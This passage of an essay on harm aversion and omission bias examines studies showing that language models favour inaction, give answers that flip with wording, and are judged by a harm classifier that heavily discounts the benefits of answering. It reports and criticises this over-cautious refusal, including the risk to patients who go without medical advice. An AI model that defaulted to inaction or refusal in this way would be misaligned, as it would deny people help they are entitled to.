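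Beckers and colleagues reply that the default may change while the utility of the money stays the same. Their formula for harm can reproduce part of the result. Suppose the default is the highest certain sum in each range, £5 in low-value rounds and £6 in high-value rounds, and each pound is worth one unit of utility. Someone offered a certain £4 could lose out either way, because the gamble might pay nothing and taking the £4 might mean missing a win. The expected harm of gambling exceeds that of taking the £4 by £1.50 in a low-value round, but by only £1 in a high-value round. A harm-averse person should therefore gamble more in the high-value rounds. The gap also grows with the certain sum, so this person should prefer gambling when that sum is small. Both predictions are right for the eight participants who clearly preferred gambling on small sums.

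But another eight participants clearly preferred gambling on larger sums. The same formula would fit them only with a negative λ, as if they wanted to be harmed. More plausibly, their utility for money has a different shape, which means that a shifting default cannot be the whole explanation. Beckers and colleagues call for experiments that could distinguish the two accounts. These would be more relevant to medicine if they involved pain or illness, since the worst outcome for Rigoli's participants was winning no money.

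### Do language models prefer to do nothing?

People now ask language models for moral advice, so researchers have started giving the models the same tests they give people. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 people chosen to represent the US population. The models recommended inaction more often than the people did.

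This could mean that the models were averse to causing harm or averse to acting. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, point out that standard dilemmas combine the two, because acting has the better consequences but causes some harm, while doing nothing follows a moral rule. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes a design that separates them by adding dilemmas in which doing nothing has the better consequences.

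Cheung and colleagues' results suggest that language models are averse to acting. Their first study tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 13 moral dilemmas, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A high λ could explain why a model refuses to harm one person to save others, but not why it also refuses to act when acting would break no rule.

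In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not show this bias. A third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in the models when the dilemmas came from Reddit posts.

The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version that its developers had trained further to be a helpful chatbot showed both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that, at least in Llama, the biases come from training the model to behave well in conversation. Human raters who judge answers one at a time may reward cautious ones without noticing that they are inconsistent with each other.

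### Asking the same question both ways

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to kill it and will stop only if the driver objects.

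Someone who thinks the deer should die will ask the friend in the first version and stay silent in the second, and someone who thinks it should live will do the reverse. A model that recommends doing nothing in both versions would let the deer suffer in one and die in the other, so its recommendations cannot reflect a consistent view about the deer. The table shows the results for five of the eight models, as percentages of the pairs.

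| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55 | 1 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 5 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 23 | 71 |

A model that answered at random would recommend inaction both times in 25% of pairs and action both times in another 25%, so the difference between the first two columns is more informative than the first column alone. The first three models lean heavily towards inaction, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leans towards action. Lee and colleagues compared two sizes of model in each of three model families, and the larger model showed less omission bias every time.

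These models are mostly small or old, and Lee and colleagues chose difficult scenarios. They kept only those on which a model gave conflicting answers when it took the perspectives of different moral theories. They did this because Ritov and Baron had found people more reluctant to vaccinate when the risk was ambiguous. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on the chosen scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all the valid ones.

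Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the instructions. On average, the bias fell when a model had to state a relevant moral principle before answering, but rose when it had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it. Stating a principle also made some models more likely to recommend action both times, so part of the improvement was a bias in the other direction.

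A bigger problem is that answering "no" always means doing nothing in this test. A model that tends to answer "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction, and Cheung and colleagues had already found that many models tend to answer "no".

### Separating a judgement from the wording

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes in presentation as trivial as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about these judgements could not be upheld.

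*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measures how much each feature of a question contributes to yes-no bias. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million trials, varying how much the models reasoned before answering. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an act, and others asked whether it opposed the act. Huang also changed the order of the possible answers and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

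Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest yes-no bias, at 0.91 out of a possible 1. A tendency to choose the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and a tendency to choose whichever answer came last for the other 0.21. There was no clear sign that the model preferred rejecting things as such.

GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no overall yes-no bias. But when Huang used neutral labels, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approving of the act or opposing it. This bias was 0.42, the largest of its kind among the models. A test that only reversed the question would have missed it. More reasoning reduced the bias to 0.22.

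Huang's main results concern the form of the question and do not measure omission bias, but they suggest a better way to test for it. When models described their decisions in their own words, they almost always committed to one course of action. Two other models classified these answers, agreeing with each other 99.3% of the time, and the classified answers closely matched ratings that the first models had given on numerical scales. Asking models to answer Lee and colleagues' paired questions in their own words would show how much of the apparent preference for inaction is a preference for the word "no".

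Until someone does this, we should not convert a model's yes-or-no answers into a λ. A weight that changes when "yes" and "no" swap places is also a poor guide to how much harm should count, because the swap is morally irrelevant. Human judgements that depend on irrelevant wording are poor guides too, although Cheung and colleagues found that people's answers were much more stable than models' answers.

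### Two dilemmas with the same numbers

Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same question might not have a single harm aversion. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person and save five, so both have a break-even λ of 4. Someone with a single λ should therefore do both if it is below 4 and neither if it is above 4.

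*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes an experiment in which researchers put each question 1,000 times to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini. Only o1-mini reasons before it answers.

| Answer | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 41.5% | 99.2% |
| Do not pull it | 30.7% | 0% |
| Push the man | 0% | 40.1% |
| Do not push him | 89.0% | 19.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model avoided a clear answer or refused to give one. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in 41.5% of cases, but never recommended pushing the man. No fixed λ can produce both results. The model's answers seem to depend on how the victim dies, and perhaps on whether his death is a means of saving the others. Whether the harm is a means of saving others is also the difference between breaking a passer-by's rib and killing Billy for his organs.

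The model that reasons before answering was much more willing to cause harm for a larger benefit. This could reflect a lower λ, but the two models also differ in other ways, and both are old.

### Fitting weights to harms and benefits

A more direct way to find a weight is to list the harms and benefits of many acts and see which weights best reproduce somebody's decisions about them. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAFETYANALYST* for a system that decides whether answering a request to a language model would be harmful.

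The system lists the people an answer could affect, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It labels each effect with its likelihood, its extent and whether it would be immediate. It then turns the labels into numbers and multiplies them by each other and by a weight for the type of action. The harmfulness of answering is the sum of these products, with harmful effects counted as positive and beneficial ones as negative.

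Li and colleagues chose the 28 weights in this calculation to match the labels on 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests. The resulting system averaged 81.2 out of 100 on public tests of classifying requests, while the best specialized system they compared it with averaged 71.7. With the fitted weights, a beneficial effect counted only 7.59% as much as a harmful one.

Taken at face value, this means that one unit of harm counts as much as 13 units of benefit, a λ of about 12. Someone who applied the same weight to resuscitation would let the patient die, because the life saved would count as 1 × 0.0759, or about 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 for the broken rib.

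However, the weights show what helps to predict the labels, which may differ from what the people or models who wrote the labels cared about. Multiplying the average numbers of people, actions and effects that the system lists gives roughly 210 harmful effects for a harmful request and 90 for a harmless one. For beneficial effects, the figures are about 205 and 185. Because the number of benefits is so similar for both kinds of request, it does little to distinguish them, and the fitting procedure would give it a low weight even if the labellers valued benefits highly. The procedure could also only shrink the weight of benefits, because Li and colleagues limited every weight to between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues suggest that the labels themselves may not sufficiently account for the benefits of being helpful.

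The fitted weights almost ignore effects that Li and colleagues class as unlikely, meaning those with a chance below 30%. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients through an allergic reaction, so these deaths would hardly count if somebody used the weights to make medical decisions. Discounting them this way is a much cruder version of the rounding that Beckers and colleagues apply to a one-in-two-million risk of a car crash.

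The system also lists preventing a death as a benefit, alongside joy and extra income, and discounts them all in the same way. On Shiffrin's view, preventing a harm can justify an injury that a pure benefit of the same size could not. A system based on her view would need to weight prevented deaths and injuries separately from pure benefits.

The discount is especially risky for medical advice, where refusing to answer can leave a patient worse off. SafetyAnalyst covers only the effects of answering, so if a patient dies because a model did not tell them to go to hospital, the death counts only as a missed benefit. NOHARM, a benchmark for medical advice from language models, counts harm from what a model leaves out as well as from what it recommends, so a model cannot get a good score just by saying as little as possible.
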